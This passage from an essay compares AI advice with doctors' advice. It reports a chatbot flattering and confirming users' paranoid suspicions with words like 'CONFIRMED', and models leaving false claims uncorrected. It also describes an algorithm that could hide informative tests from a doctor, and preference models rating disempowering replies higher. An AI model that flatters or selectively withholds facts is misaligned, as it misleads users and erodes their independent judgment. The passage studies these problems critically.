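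A company can also change its models faster than a region changes its doctors. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Users who relied on the older model's manner would have had no say in the change.

These results show that models differ in how they treat a user's values, but not how each model weighs living longer against living independently. To compare models with the Vermont towns, researchers could describe the same prostate patient to several models without saying what he cares about. If some models recommended surgery and others recommended waiting, the cause would be differences in the models' own values or in their beliefs about the facts. The researchers could then add the patient's priorities to the description and see whether the models began to agree.

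It is also hard to tell from conversations how much a model's advice changes what people do. Many users in Sharma and colleagues' study accepted the chatbot's judgment of a partner or colleague, but a woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may have decided to leave before she asked. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning the advice a chatbot gives about a mortgage or a moral dilemma, as in the experiments on torn knee ligaments.

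A system can influence a decision without recommending anything, by choosing which facts to show. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, describe an algorithm that picks the tests a doctor will see before she makes a diagnosis. In their example, the true importance of three tests is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes it is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true importance to her expected error. Including it adds the square of her mistake about it:

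All three tests: (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0² + (0.15 − 0.1)² = 0.2525

Second and third tests only: 0.3² + 0² + (0.15 − 0.1)² = 0.0925

The algorithm does best for this patient by hiding the most informative test, because the doctor would misread it. But suppose she learns a test's true importance after using it once. Over three patients, showing her everything produces a total error of 0.2525, while hiding that test produces 0.0925 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.2725. An algorithm meant to reduce error over the long run should therefore show her the test and let her make mistakes at first.

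This is a mathematical model, so it doesn't show that any real system hides facts in this way. But doctors know the temptation it describes well. McLellan also withheld a fact because she expected patients to act on it unwisely. Noti and colleagues point out that nothing in the mathematics separates simplifying from manipulating. One practical difference for the person deciding is whether she can find out what the system left out.

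### Telling people what they want to hear

A model that flatters a user serves him no better than a cardiologist who gives a patient a stent because the patient wrongly thinks it will prevent a heart attack. Flattery can look like deference because the model goes along with what the user says.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, the chatbot most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing too readily, and only rarely by making something up. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were following them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built further suspicions on that answer and asked again. A chatbot that is available all night has more chances to reinforce suspicions this way than a doctor who sees a patient once a month.

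Models can also leave a mistake uncorrected without endorsing it. In the misinformation test, most models typically neither repeated the false claim nor mentioned it. The stent experiment showed that silence can leave a false belief in place.

Users like AI systems to agree with them. When people rated their conversations with Claude, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Misinformed chemotherapy patients also tended to rate their doctors' communication highly. Neither finding proves that people gave good ratings because they were falsely comforted, but that is the obvious explanation.

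This matters more for AI because developers use people's ratings to train their models. They often do so through a preference model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but also that many people may really want to defer.

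Asking users to rate advice a month later might help tell these explanations apart. Someone who had sent the chatbot's message to his partner would know by then how it turned out. But most of the users in the study who had acted on false beliefs still held them, and would presumably rate the chatbot well again.
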